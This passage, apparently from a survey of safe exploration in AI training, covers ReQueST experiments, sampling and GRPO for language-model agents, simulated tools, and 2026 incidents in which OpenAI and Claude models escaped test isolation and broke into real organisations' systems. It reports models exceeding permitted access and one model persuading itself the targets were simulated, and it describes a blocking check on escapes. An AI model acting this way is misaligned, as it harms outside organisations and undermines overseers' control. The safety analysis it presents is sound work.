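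The more serious problem is that the data for the generative model came from random behaviour in these experiments, and random behaviour can be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that one model can serve many later tasks, so the harm happens once. They also suggest using safe demonstrations instead.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried that with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The program saw a three-dimensional arena through a simulated camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors, told to cover the arena thoroughly and stay safe, spent 160 hours exploring it, and the program learned its generative model from their recordings. A person then spent ten hours rating clips generated by the model, drawing a curve to show how good each moment was. Raters could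 take a minute or more over a clip lasting less than a second, whereas a supervisor who intervenes during real behaviour has to react in time.

An ordinary learner collected all three apples but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST collected only two apples on average, but it caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, all of them mistakes by the contractors. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the finished program was about as safe as before. It could learn about the edge without those recordings because the raters had given low scores to positions close to it.

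Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning zone. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its hand. The engineers could train the generative model on plastic cups, but they would have to hope that its predictions carried over to porcelain. In helicopter aerobatics, ordinary people can't explore safely, so an expert would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres. A person must also be able to recognise the danger in a clip, which may not be possible when a more advanced system causes subtle harm.

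### How language-model agents explore

Programs built on language models can now operate other software, and they learn much of this by trial and error. A language model writes its output in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it picks each one at random according to probabilities it has learned. When it works as an *agent*, some of this text consists of commands that other software carries out. It therefore needs no separate exploration rule, since another attempt at the same task can produce different commands. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how varied they are:

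pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the model's score for token i. If there are two possible tokens and the rarer one has a 1% chance at T = 1, its chance is 0.14% at T = 0.7 and 4.5% at T = 1.5.

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) had a model make 16 attempts per task at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The training method, GRPO, scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, so training needs attempts with different rewards.

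This exploration is less arbitrary than epsilon-greedy, because most of the probability is on commands that would make sense to a person. But rare actions still occur over many attempts. Li and colleagues trained for 64 rounds, or at least 1,024 attempts. An action that occurs in one attempt in a thousand has a 64% chance of occurring at least once in 1,024 attempts. If an attempt succeeds, training also reinforces any harmful step it contains.

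How much harm an agent's action can do depends on whether its effects stay inside the test environment. An agent that deletes files on a disposable copy of a computer does no damage, because the engineers can restore the copy. If it sends an email, buys a plane ticket or deletes records from a customer's account, the effects reach other people, and resetting the agent's computer doesn't undo them. Leike and Reddy used sending an embarrassing email to one's boss as an example of an unsafe state.

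### Simulated tools

Developers can avoid such effects by replacing the real tools with imitations. The training system in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) actually runs code but gives the agent mock versions of many other tools. Some of these follow fixed rules, and others use a language model to generate responses. *GTM* (2025) trains a single model to imitate a wide range of tools, and *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) simulates the tasks, the user and the judge of success as well as the tools. According to *CM2* (2026), simulation by language models has become the dominant approach to training agents that use tools. Developers usually simulate tools to save money and time, since real services charge for each request and respond slowly, but an imitation that only produces text also can't send anything to anyone.

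Li and colleagues compared two ways of training a language model on office tasks involving documents, calendars and email. The model first learned from examples and then by trial and error, either in the benchmark's own software or in a simulation of it run by another language model, o4-mini, which also judged the result. The researchers then tested every version in the benchmark's software.

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
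| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then trial and error in the benchmark's software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then trial and error in the simulation | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulation trained the agent better than the benchmark's own software did, probably because its error messages were more helpful rather than because it was more accurate. When a command failed, the benchmark's software returned a short fixed message, whereas o4-mini generated an explanation, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. *GenEnv* (2025) cites similar work in which agents trained on simulated user interfaces did about as well as agents trained on real ones.

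The reward in these experiments did not account for harm. It was 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing, so an agent that emailed the wrong person still got full reward if it finished. An agent can learn careless habits in such a simulation and keep them when the tools are real. Penalising harm would also require the simulator to predict it correctly, but o4-mini fills in missing information with invented details, which in one example included a customer's address, date of birth and payment details. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulated responses may differ systematically from those of real systems. Simulated tools can help with safety if people use them to look for harm, and *CM2* credits an earlier system, ToolEmu, with finding risky behaviour in this way.

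### When agents reached real systems

Some tests need real software because they measure what an agent can do to it. The developer has to isolate these tests from the outside world. In 2026, the two leading American AI companies each disclosed that the isolation had failed during tests of hacking skill. In both cases, the models ran without some of the public versions' safeguards.

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the solutions to the test. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on this narrow goal, and later said they had also used accounts on four other services.

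The announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a review of a few hundred records could easily have missed them. The prompt said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner.

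OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be closed, while Anthropic's went through an opening that nobody knew about. Anthropic considers its case closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. But its three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised this and continued, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given this model internet access.

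These incidents show that the two conditions for safe simulation conflict. A more realistic test gives better evidence about real behaviour, but it also makes it harder for an agent to notice when it has reached a real system. Anthropic notes that a realistic target isn't clear evidence that the exercise is over. Telling the agent that nothing is real makes this worse, because the agent then has no reason to be cautious if the isolation fails. Giving it a clear list of the systems it may touch would be safer, and Anthropic thinks this would probably have prevented its incidents.

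The incidents happened during testing, but they also affected training, which uses similar environments. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. Anthropic wanted time to add live monitoring and strengthen its isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the two companies could face formal EU investigations as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

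Anthropic has also added an automatic check, which Dey described for Reuters. If the check detects an attempt to leave a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Blocker from the Atari experiments was similar, but it let the game continue. Ending the task gives an agent fewer chances within one run to find a case that the check misses, though training could still reward any escape that gets through.
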